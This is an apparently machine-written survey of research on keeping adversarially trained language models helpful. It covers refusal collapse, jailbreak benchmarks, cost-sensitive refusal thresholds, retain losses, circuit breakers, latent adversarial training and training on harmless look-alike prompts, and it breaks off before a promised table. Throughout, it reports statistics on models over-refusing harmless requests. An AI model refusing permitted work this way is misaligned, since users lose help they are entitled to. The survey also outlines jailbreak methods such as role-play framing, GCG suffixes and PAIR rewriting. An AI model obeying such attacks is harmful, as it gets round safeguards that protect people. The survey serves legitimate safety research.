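# Keeping adversarially trained language models helpful: methods that prevent blanket refusal

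## Why a model trained against attacks learns to refuse

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a bank account. Users get around this training with jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a forbidden request in a role-play, a hypothetical or an invented professional need so that the model answers a request it would refuse if asked plainly. The most direct countermeasure is adversarial training, in which developers collect or generate prompts that jailbreak the model and train it to respond safely to them, which in practice mostly means refusing.

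Refusals then spread to requests that deserve an answer. In the extreme case, called refusal collapse, the model refuses nearly everything, or nearly everything that resembles an attack. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model originally answered 92.4% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. After latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of rewriting its prompts, it answered only one of them. It had also stopped giving harmful answers to plain harmful requests, so judged by a safety test alone, it looked nearly perfect. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fared better under the same method, but the share of harmless questions it answered still fell from 94.8%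 to 55.2%.

### Attacker, defender and judge

Adversarial training has three roles. The defender is the language model being trained to answer safely and helpfully. The attacker is a model or algorithm that writes prompts meant to make the defender fail, usually by rewriting a plain harmful or harmless request, called a seed prompt. The judge is a classifier or language model that labels prompts and responses. In reinforcement learning, where the defender learns from scores instead of example answers, those labels supply the reward.

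The simplest form of adversarial training uses attacks that never change. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, because the attack algorithms available then were too slow to run inside a training loop. It also describes an intermediate version by Ge and colleagues, who generated new attacks four times during training.

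Self-RedTeam, proposed by Liu and colleagues, trains the attacker alongside the defender throughout. A single model plays both roles. It rewrites a seed prompt as an attack, answers that attack as the defender, and learns from the judge's verdict on both turns. The argument for this extra work is that a model learns narrowly against a fixed opponent. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 50.5% of adversarially framed harmful prompts after training on fixed attacks, and to 37.2% after training against an attacker that was also learning. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also writes less varied attacks. One such attacker buried the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 29.8% of the co-trained attacker's output.

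The judge has to label refusals separately from harm. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. A judge that labels only harm gives the correct command and a lecture about violence the same mark, because both are harmless. Rao and colleagues tried using Llama Guard 2, a harm classifier, as a refusal detector by counting every safe response as a refusal. It scored 64.1 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Their own classifier, trained on explicit refusal labels, scored 92.8.

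### Two error rates

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *x*₁ to *x*_N are the attack prompts, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the defender's response to one of them, and the classifier *c* returns 1 if that response carries out the harmful behaviour *y* and 0 if it does not.

The opposite error is over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the defender refuses, and compliance is the share it answers. Some responses are partial refusals, in which the model refuses and then answers anyway. In *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of harmless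 prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

Neither rate means much without the other. Take 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with half of each hundred phrased like a jailbreak, and four imaginary defenders:

| Defender | Harmful responses to the 100 harmful prompts | Refusals of the 100 harmless prompts | ASR | Over-refusal | Compliance |
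|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses whatever is harmful or phrased like a jailbreak | 0 | 50 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges most prompts correctly | 5 | 8 | 5% | 8% | 92% |

Ranked by ASR, the defender that refuses everything ties for first place. The one most people would want to use comes third.

Real models tend to fall along a line between the two extremes. Among 32 models from eight families, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the share of toxic prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts refused. Those models date from 2024 and earlier, and within most families the newer ones refused fewer harmless prompts, so the relationship is not fixed.

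### The benchmarks

Six test sets recur in this literature, and some have known weaknesses, such as prompts that have become too easy for strong models.

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. It has no harmless prompts, so a defender that always refuses gets a perfect score.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), holds about 262,000 prompts with responses, of four types: 50,050 plain harmful, 50,050 plain harmless, 82,728 adversarially framed harmful and 78,706 adversarially framed harmless. A separate test set has 2,000 adversarially framed harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.
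- WildGuardTest, from Rao and colleagues, consists of 1,725 prompt–response pairs, plain and adversarial. Three annotators labelled each pair for harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal.
- XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts of ten types ("Where can I buy a can of coke?" is one) and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts.
- OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model produced by rewriting toxic ones, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.
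- AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes version 2.0 as a fixed set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares two models' responses. Since such judges favour long answers, most researchers report the corrected win rate from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).

### The refusal rule

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, show how much training on attacks alone can increase refusals. They collected jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct some of the time, paired each with a safe response from the model itself, and fine-tuned the model on the hardest half. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusals rose from 22.4% to 83.8% on adversarially framed harmless prompts and from 4.5% to 32.0% on plain harmless prompts. The attack data caused most of this increase, since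 a control model that got the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts refused 32.4% of the adversarially framed harmless prompts and hardly changed on the plain ones.

A short calculation explains why. Let *p* be the probability that a prompt is harmful, given every feature of it that the defender can pick up. Suppose that complying with a harmful prompt loses reward *a* relative to refusing it, and that refusing a harmless prompt loses reward *b* relative to answering it. The two options then have these expected losses:

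- complying loses *p* × *a*
- refusing loses (1 − *p*) × *b*

Refusing is better when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold, for any choice between two classes whose errors are penalized differently. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If the two errors are penalized equally, the defender should refuse once a prompt is more likely harmful than not. If a harmful answer is penalized nine times as heavily as a false refusal, the threshold drops to one in ten, and the best policy refuses many prompts that are probably innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that is right to decline a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

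The rule leads to blanket refusal in two cases. If every training prompt is an attack, *p* is always 1, and refusing everything is optimal for any *b*, provided *a* is above zero. If the judge scores only harm, *b* is 0, so the threshold is 0 and refusing never scores worse than answering. In a game between a defender and an attacker, always refusing can also be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour.

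But *p* can differ between prompts, which explains the more common, partial form of collapse. In one experiment, *WildTeaming at Scale* fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B base model on ordinary instructions plus adversarially framed harmful prompts, with no harmless prompts in the same style. The resulting model refused 54.8% of adversarially framed harmless prompts, against 0.8% for a comparison model trained only on the ordinary instructions. On XSTest's plainly worded harmless prompts it refused 7.2%, slightly fewer than the comparison model's 8.4%. The rule predicts this pattern because the ordinary instructions kept *p* low for plain wording, while almost every training prompt in jailbreak style was harmful, so the style itself became sufficient grounds for refusal. The refusal rate can stay well below 100%, as it did here, because the rule describes the best policy for a given reward, which a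 finite amount of fine-tuning may not reach.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation at the level of words. Safety fine-tuning pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and the model learns to associate cues in those prompts, called "refusal triggers", with refusing. Some of these cues are harmful, but others are innocent phrases that appeared alongside them, and these cause refusals wherever they occur. Röttger and colleagues had already attributed Llama 2's refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

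The share of harmful prompts also differs between training and use, and the rule is very sensitive to it. Elkan shows how to correct for this shift, assuming that only the proportions of harmful and harmless prompts change, not what each kind looks like. Suppose half the training prompts are harmful and a certain phrasing has *p* = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one real prompt in a hundred is harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, and *p* falls to about 0.08. If *a* is nine times *b*, the threshold is 0.1, so the rule refuses this phrasing in training but answers it in use.

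*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) calculates the trade-off between false refusals and harmful answers for models that accept images. In one set of tests, attaching a blank image to a question raised refusals of harmless requests by 20 to 39 percentage points, but also prevented some harmful answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many times worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal. The break-even ratio varied by a factor of 2.4 across three models, and by a factor of 100 depending on the assumed share of harmful prompts, which the study did not measure. Without an estimate of that share, a developer cannot tell whether a given level of caution is too high.

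Changing the threshold alone reduces one type of error but increases the other. In *RISA* (2026), a paper on refusal calibration, a higher refusal threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but weakened protection on harmful prompts. To lower both error rates, a defender has to better distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so that *p* is close to 0 or 1 for each prompt.

### What each remedy changes

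Adding harmless prompts to the training mix lowers *p* for whatever features they share with attacks. The simplest method is to add look-alikes, which are harmless prompts with the wording or form of harmful ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines 5,000 harmful prompts with 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 prompts from XSTest, which are included to discourage refusals triggered by certain words. Other developers search automatically for harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses, or reward the attacker for finding them. Liu and colleagues take half their seed prompts from harmless requests, because a defender that met only harmful ones could win by refusing every time. Researchers who favour these methods attribute collapse to training data that never required the defender to tell harmless look-alikes from attacks.

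Other researchers attribute the problem to the reward, and change *a* and *b*. Some of their methods score helpfulness and safety separately and use a gate, a rule that decides which score applies to each prompt or response. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on harm and adjusts *a* during training through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises when the defender exceeds the limit and falls when it stays within it. Steerable policies let whoever deploys the model adjust the ratio after training to make it more or less cautious. Their developers argue that no single ratio suits both a children's tutor and a security laboratory.

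A retain loss changes the training update by penalising the defender for drifting from its earlier behaviour on harmless data. The reasoning is that the original model already answered harmless requests well, so safety training should disturb that behaviour as little as possible. Computing the loss requires harmless prompts, so it also changes the training mix. Some researchers suspect that all of these remedies have a downside, because pressure to answer more harmless prompts may also make the defender easier to jailbreak.

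## Losses on harmless data that preserve existing abilities

Safety training teaches a model to refuse a few thousand harmful prompts, but every update also changes weights that the model uses for recipes, essays and code. A loss computed only on harmful prompts does not measure the damage to these other abilities. Researchers who favour retain losses therefore treat over-refusal as a form of forgetting and use the standard remedy, which is to keep training the model on the old tasks while it learns the new one.

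A retain loss is easy to add to adversarial training because ordinary chat data is inexpensive, the original model can write the target answers, and training simply adds the two losses together, whatever attack is used. It can also have a large effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports a test on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, that changed only the weight on the retain loss. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 increased compliance from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.1% to 1.8%.

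### The combined objective

Training minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*_safety(θ) + λ *L*_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the defender's weights and λ sets how heavily the retain term counts.

The safety term uses harmful prompts, usually under attack. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, build it from two parts. A "toward" loss, −log *P*(refusal), falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and an "away" loss, −log(1 − *P*(harmful answer)), falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The retain term uses harmless prompts with no attack present, and it comes in two common forms:

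- The supervised form is −log *P*_θ(*y* | *x*), where *y* is a good reference answer to the harmless prompt *x*. It trains the defender to produce that particular answer.
- The KL form compares the defender with a frozen copy of the original model. At each token of the answer it adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, which is zero only if they agree exactly.

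Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If safety training shifts these probabilities to 50% each, the KL penalty on that token is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training reverses them to 10% and 90%, the penalty is about 1.76.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the supervised form on Llama 2 and the KL form on Llama 3, and found that KL generally preserved performance better. They suspect that mediocre reference answers can make a strong model worse. However, the KL form also preserves the original model's false refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment* switches to the supervised form for Llama 2 7B, which refused 28% of XSTest's harmless prompts before any further training.

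### Four methods from 2024

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, trains a model on text attacks. It generates them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that appends a string of tokens to a harmful prompt and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a harmful answer more likely. The toward and away losses train the model to refuse the prompt with the string attached. When Sheshadri and colleagues reran R2D2 on Llama 2 7B, they alternated this training with fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of instructional conversations, to preserve the model's chat ability. The run needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training.

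R2D2 also protected poorly against attacks it was not trained on. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested an R2D2 version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of harmful prompts, but PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 59.9%. The model scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, against 7.60 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two models were fine-tuned.

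Continuous adversarial training reduces computation by skipping the search for adversarial words. A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the attacker changes these vectors directly with gradient steps, within a size limit. Xhonneux and colleagues developed the method for chat models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), after earlier work on text encoders such as BERT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes an objective split in the same way as R2D2's, with an adversarial loss that trains the model to respond harmlessly under attack and a utility loss that preserves the pre-trained model's abilities.

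In latent adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the model's internal activations at four layers, only at the prompt's positions, choosing the perturbation that most favours the harmful answer over the refusal. They then update the weights so that the model refuses anyway. They compute the retain loss on UltraChat without the perturbation. Training took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate under PAIR fell from 8.9% to 3.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Compliance stayed at 99.8% on harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

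Circuit breakers use no attacker at all. Zou and colleagues take texts containing harmful answers and train the model so that its internal representation of them becomes unrelated to the original model's. The safety loss is the cosine similarity between the two, cut off at zero. The retain loss is the distance between the new and original representations of harmless text, so it acts on the model's internal state instead of its output. The weights change over the *T* training steps:

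- at step *t*, the safety loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*)
- at step *t*, the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*

Training therefore starts with all the weight on the disruption loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over ten attack settings fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. Refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

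These methods now serve mostly as baselines. Self-RedTeam replaces the perturbations with its co-trained attacker, and *Fail-Closed Alignment* trains the model to refuse after its existing refusal mechanisms have been disabled. Both keep the retain term. Liu and colleagues use a supervised loss alongside reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning alone could hurt open-ended conversation. They compute this loss on 30,000 harmless examples that the original model answered. They also penalise divergence from the starting model on every token the defender generates.

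### Latent training and circuit breakers side by side

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare latent adversarial training and circuit breakers with Self-RedTeam on two newer models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, compliance on XSTest and on WildJailbreak's adversarially framed harmless prompts, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate.

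| Defender | ASR | XSTest compliance | WildJailbreak compliance | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 23.7% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 24.7 |
| with latent adversarial training | 6.2% | 0.4% | 82.4% | 9.7 |
| with circuit breakers | 10.7% | 93.6% | 89.2% | 25.7 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 8.0% | 94.8% | 90.8% | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 30.3% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 35.0 |
| with latent adversarial training | 6.2% | 55.2% | 88.4% | 32.2 |
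| with circuit breakers | 29.7% | 95.2% | 99.6% | 35.5 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 17.2% | 96.4% | 97.6% | 35.8 |

Latent adversarial training gave both the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and the lowest compliance on each model. Circuit breakers preserved the models' abilities, but they barely improved safety on Qwen, while cutting ASR by more than half on Llama. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to architecture and layer choice. They have an interest in the result because they were comparing rival methods with their own, and there is no reason to expect settings chosen for Llama 3 and Mistral to suit Qwen.

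The 0.4% figure is hard to reconcile with the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B. The base models differ slightly, but the test prompts probably matter more. *Fail-Closed Alignment* also tested latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B and also counted refusals by matching key phrases, but found 60% compliance on 50 XSTest prompts. GPT-4's imitations of harmful requests were evidently much easier to recognise as harmless than XSTest's questions. On four other models in the same study, XSTest compliance after latent adversarial training ranged from 10% to 86%. Some loss of compliance is therefore normal, and the near-total loss on Llama 3.1 is the worst reported case.

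After latent adversarial training, Llama answered 82.4% of harmless prompts that imitate jailbreaks but almost none of XSTest's short, plain questions. This is probably because the method uses perturbations instead of written jailbreaks. The harmful prompts in training are plain requests, so the model learns to refuse plainly worded requests about dangerous things.

### Why ordinary chat data misses look-alike prompts

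A retain loss constrains the defender only on the kinds of prompts in its data. The UltraChat dataset has plenty of requests for explanations and essays, but few harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as how to kill a process or shoot a photograph. A defender that refuses whenever such a verb appears can therefore achieve a low loss on both the safety and retain data. The usual ability tests will not reveal the problem, because their questions resemble the chat data. Multiple-choice tests are even weaker at detecting it, since researchers usually score them by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, which gives the model no way to refuse.

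The results in *Fail-Closed Alignment* fit this account. Averaged over its five models, continuous adversarial training lowered accuracy on six general tests from 63.4% to 62.7% and compliance on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from 98.4% to 94.7%. Compliance on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 92.4% to 46.4%. After latent adversarial training, accuracy was 62.1%, and compliance was 94.0% on Alpaca and 61.2% on XSTest.

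Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of over-refusal in the gradients, which determine how each training example changes the weights. Let *ḡ* be the average gradient from harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss on some other prompt. A gradient descent step of size η using *ḡ* changes the loss on that other prompt by about −η⟨*ḡ*, *g*⟩, where the inner product ⟨*ḡ*, *g*⟩ measures how far the two gradients point the same way.

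Chen and colleagues found little similarity between the gradients of harmful prompts and those of ordinary harmless prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Learning to refuse attacks therefore hardly changes the loss on ordinary chat, so a retain loss on such data corrects almost nothing.

For harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the gradients for harmful prompts were more similar to the gradient for refusing than to the gradient for answering. Each safety training step therefore made refusal more likely relative to answering. In tests on three models, 70% to 84% of these look-alike prompts met the researchers' mathematical condition for this effect. The predicted shifts correlated only moderately with the measured ones (0.24 to 0.37), so gradient overlap explains some of the over-refusal but leaves much of it unexplained.

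The damage is concentrated in prompts that resemble the attacks, which weakens the forgetting argument. If safety training simply eroded old abilities, rehearsing a broad sample of them should protect most harmless requests. The pattern looks more like overgeneralising from safety training than forgetting. The retain loss still helps, but how much depends heavily on which prompts it includes.

### What goes into the retain set

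Zou and colleagues put UltraChat and XSTest in their retain set. For Llama 3 they added examples of correct refusals, because rerouting can damage the model's ability to refuse correctly as well as its other abilities. Leaving these examples out made the model more robust but less capable.

*Fail-Closed Alignment* trains a model over ten rounds. Each round finds a direction in the model's activations that carries refusal, removes it along with all earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse harmful prompts without them. The model should develop several independent ways of refusing, so that a jailbreak that suppresses one leaves others working. This training could also make the model refuse too readily, so the retain loss, computed with nothing removed from the activations, covers XSTest prompts as well as Alpaca's.

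The original model writes all the target answers. When the researchers used ready-made answers instead, mostly from another model, both safety and compliance were worse. They suspect that the defender picks up superficial differences in style.

With this recipe the five models averaged 79.6% compliance on XSTest, against 61.2% for latent adversarial training, and had a slightly lower ASR (1.6% against 2.1%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance). But the recipe trains on 200 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, leaving 50 for testing. None of the 50 appears in training, which rules out simple memorisation, but they belong to the same ten types as the training prompts, and the same people wrote them. Latent adversarial training had only UltraChat in its retain set, so it did not train on any of these harmless prompts.

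The scores are also imprecise because the test has only 50 prompts. Llama-3-8B complied with 46 of them, or 92%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%.

The same problem may affect the comparison by Liu and colleagues. The published recipe for circuit breakers trains on XSTest, so if they followed it, the 93.6% and 95.2% compliance in their table came partly from prompts used in training. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are a fairer test of circuit breakers, and Llama's compliance on them fell from 98.4% to 89.2%.

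Including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the retain set is sensible, and training on such prompts has become a separate method. Reporting results on the benchmark used for training is a problem, however, so a developer who trains on XSTest needs a test from another source.

### Constraining the gradient

Chen and colleagues propose a different use of harmless data. Their method, GOAL, fine-tunes on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes, and edits the look-alikes' gradients before applying them:

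1. Compute the gradient for each harmful prompt and stack the results in a matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a matrix, to extract the top ten. These directions span the "refusal subspace". Let *P* be the projection onto it.
3. During training, replace each look-alike gradient *g* with *g* − *Pg*, and leave the harmful and ordinary gradients as they are.

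In two dimensions, suppose the refusal subspace is the horizontal axis and the gradient on a harmless look-alike prompt is (3, 4). GOAL drops the horizontal component and uses (0, 4). A small step of size η then lowers the loss on that prompt by about 16η instead of 25η, so the defender still learns to answer it, but more slowly.

The projection removes the part of the helpfulness gradient that lies in the refusal subspace. The researchers remove it because, inside that subspace, the gradient for answering a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one often overlaps with the gradient for refusing it, so a step there can make refusal more likely too. The projection reduces the relative pull toward refusal only where that overlap is large enough. It should also protect safety. The subspace holds 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient, so steps that avoid it should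 do little to undo refusals of real attacks.

GOAL adds a contrastive loss that pushes apart the model's final-layer representations of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The table shows the results of each stage on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first four columns give compliance on sets of harmless prompts, and the last gives the share of safe responses to 516 harmful prompts.

| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | CoCoNot | Safe responses |
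|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.0% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same data | 89.8% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 97.9% |
| With projection | 92.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 88.9% | 98.1% |
| With projection and contrastive loss | 95.1% | 77.0% | 97.0% | 90.2% | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. On OR-Bench-Hard, plain fine-tuning accounted for about 40 of the 50 points gained, while the projection added 6 and the contrastive loss 5. The projection mattered more on Gemma-7B, where plain fine-tuning lowered OR-Bench-Hard compliance from 62.3% to 58.1% and adding the projection raised it to 66.0%.

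Chen and colleagues also train on 25 XSTest prompts and 50 from OR-Bench-Hard, so OKTest and CoCoNot, which supplied no training prompts, give cleaner evidence. On Llama-2-7B, the projection alone added 1.7 points on OKTest and 0.8 on CoCoNot. Training took 9.55 minutes, against 9.53 for plain fine-tuning, plus about two minutes to find the subspace. The safety tests used fixed lists of harmful requests, with no attacker that adapted to the trained model, so they do not establish how well the projection works inside adversarial training.

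## Training on harmless prompts that look like attacks

In Chen and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, most of the regained compliance came from the training data. Many researchers conclude more broadly that over-refusal comes mainly from gaps in the training data.

They argue that reacting to a prompt's wording is easier than working out what the user wants, and just as accurate if the training set always pairs that wording with a refusal. Only harmless prompts with the same wording correct the habit, because a defender that reacts to the wording wrongly refuses them.

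Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *DeShortcut-Align* while training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. The safety reward was close to its maximum after about 40 steps, but refusals of harmless prompts kept rising until about step 100. By then the training signal had nearly vanished because the reward had so little left to correct.

The researchers then masked the words of each harmful prompt one at a time to find those that most affected the refusal, and had GPT-4o write harmless look-alikes that kept these words. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning, adding these look-alikes to the training data cut the average over-refusal rate on three benchmarks from 74.3% to 28.7%, while safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 99.9% to 98.4%. With supervised fine-tuning, over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 28.0% and safe responses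 from 90.2% to 85.9%. Look-alikes built around randomly chosen words lowered over-refusal less, to 35.3%, and reduced safe responses more, to 80.2%.

In an early large-scale experiment, *WildTeaming at Scale* added 50,000 plain and 50,000 adversarially framed harmless prompts to the harmful ones used to train Llama 2 7B. Refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts fell from 54.4% to 1.6%, while the attack success rate (ASR) on adversarially framed harmful prompts rose from 0.2% to 1.7%. The harmless prompts had to match the attacks in style. A model trained only on plain prompts, both harmful and harmless, refused just 1.2% of jailbreak-style harmless prompts, but its ASR was 57.5%.

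### Mining hard prompts from the model's own failures

Gupta and colleagues, whose attack-only training made Llama 3 refuse so much, also ran the most controlled test of mixing, on that model and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose the harmful half of the data as follows:

1. They sampled 5,000 adversarially framed harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one 64 times.
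2. Three classifiers labelled every answer by majority vote. The share of harmful answers is the prompt's harmful rate, so a prompt with 16 harmful answers out of 64 scores 0.25.
3. They kept only prompts with a rate above 0 and below 1. A prompt that never works has nothing to teach, and one that always works yields no safe answer to copy. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model.
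4. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, chosen at random.

The harmless half of the training data was built from harmless prompts framed to look like attacks. The model answered each prompt four times, and prompts it refused all four times were removed, so the training data omits the worst cases of over-refusal. For the 8B model, this filter removed about 9% of the prompts.

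They built five training sets from this material:

- Hard: the harmful prompts, sorted from the highest harmful rate to the lowest
- Random: the same harmful prompts in random order
- Control: ordinary harmless prompts with the model's own answers
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard sequence, alternating one to one with look-alikes
- Random-Mixed: the Random sequence, alternating with the same look-alikes

The researchers report results for each model after it has trained on half of its harmful prompts, so Hard has trained on only the hardest half and Random on a random half. Most prompts in the easier half succeed at most three times in 64, and the researchers judged that these add little. They chose this cutoff after looking at the distribution, which they acknowledge as a weakness. The table's control row shows the run that matches the mixed sets in length.

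| Model and training set | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | Refusal of jailbreak-style harmless prompts, WildJailbreak | Same, WildGuardMix | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, Control | 13.6% | 5.0% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| 8B, Hard | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, Random | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
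| 8B, Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, Control | 15.7% | 8.2% | 15.2% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| 3B, Hard | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B, Hard-Mixed | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, Random-Mixed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

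Mixing harmless jailbreak-style prompts into the training data reduced the refusal rate on such prompts from 74–84% to 30–51% for the 8B model and from 90–94% to 52–72% for the 3B model. It also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points for the 8B model and by 2.3 to 5.9 points for the 3B model.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. With the Hard set on the 8B model, mixing reduced over-refusal by 34.8 points and raised ASR by 3.0 points. If half of the jailbreak-style prompts a deployed model receives are harmful, mixing is worthwhile unless one harmful answer is more than about 12 times as bad as one false refusal.

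Gupta and colleagues conclude that the mixed models' ASR stays well below the original's, but on WildGuardMix the 8B Random-Mixed model has a higher ASR than the original (4.4% against 3.2%) and refuses nearly twice as many jailbreak-style harmless prompts. Fine-tuning itself explains part of this, since the control model, which was fine-tuned on ordinary harmless prompts, also became less safe and refused more. Compared with the control, Random-Mixed had a lower ASR on WildJailbreak (7.9% against 13.6%) and refused about as many of that benchmark's harmless prompts.

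### The hardest half or a random half

When the training mix included harmless look-alikes, using the hardest half of the harmful prompts instead of a random half lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 2.8 points for the 8B model and 3.4 points for the 3B model. It also raised refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts by 11 to 19 points. Without look-alikes, the choice of harmful prompts made little difference because the attack success rate was already near zero.

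Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, while a random half of the prompts includes easier attacks that teach finer distinctions. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. The intent of a prompt that usually fools the model is probably hard to detect, which leaves the prompt's style as the easiest cue to learn.

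### Harmless prompts built from the refusal triggers

Gupta and colleagues matched the harmless prompts to the attacks by style, while Xue and colleagues matched them to the content of individual harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. They then checked that GPT-4o would answer each new prompt, and trained the defender to answer it too.

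They used this method to make 248 harmless prompts and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They tested "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which initially refuse few requests. The table shows refusals on four harmless test sets and attack success rate (ASR) on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests. Koala contains ordinary dialogue prompts, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

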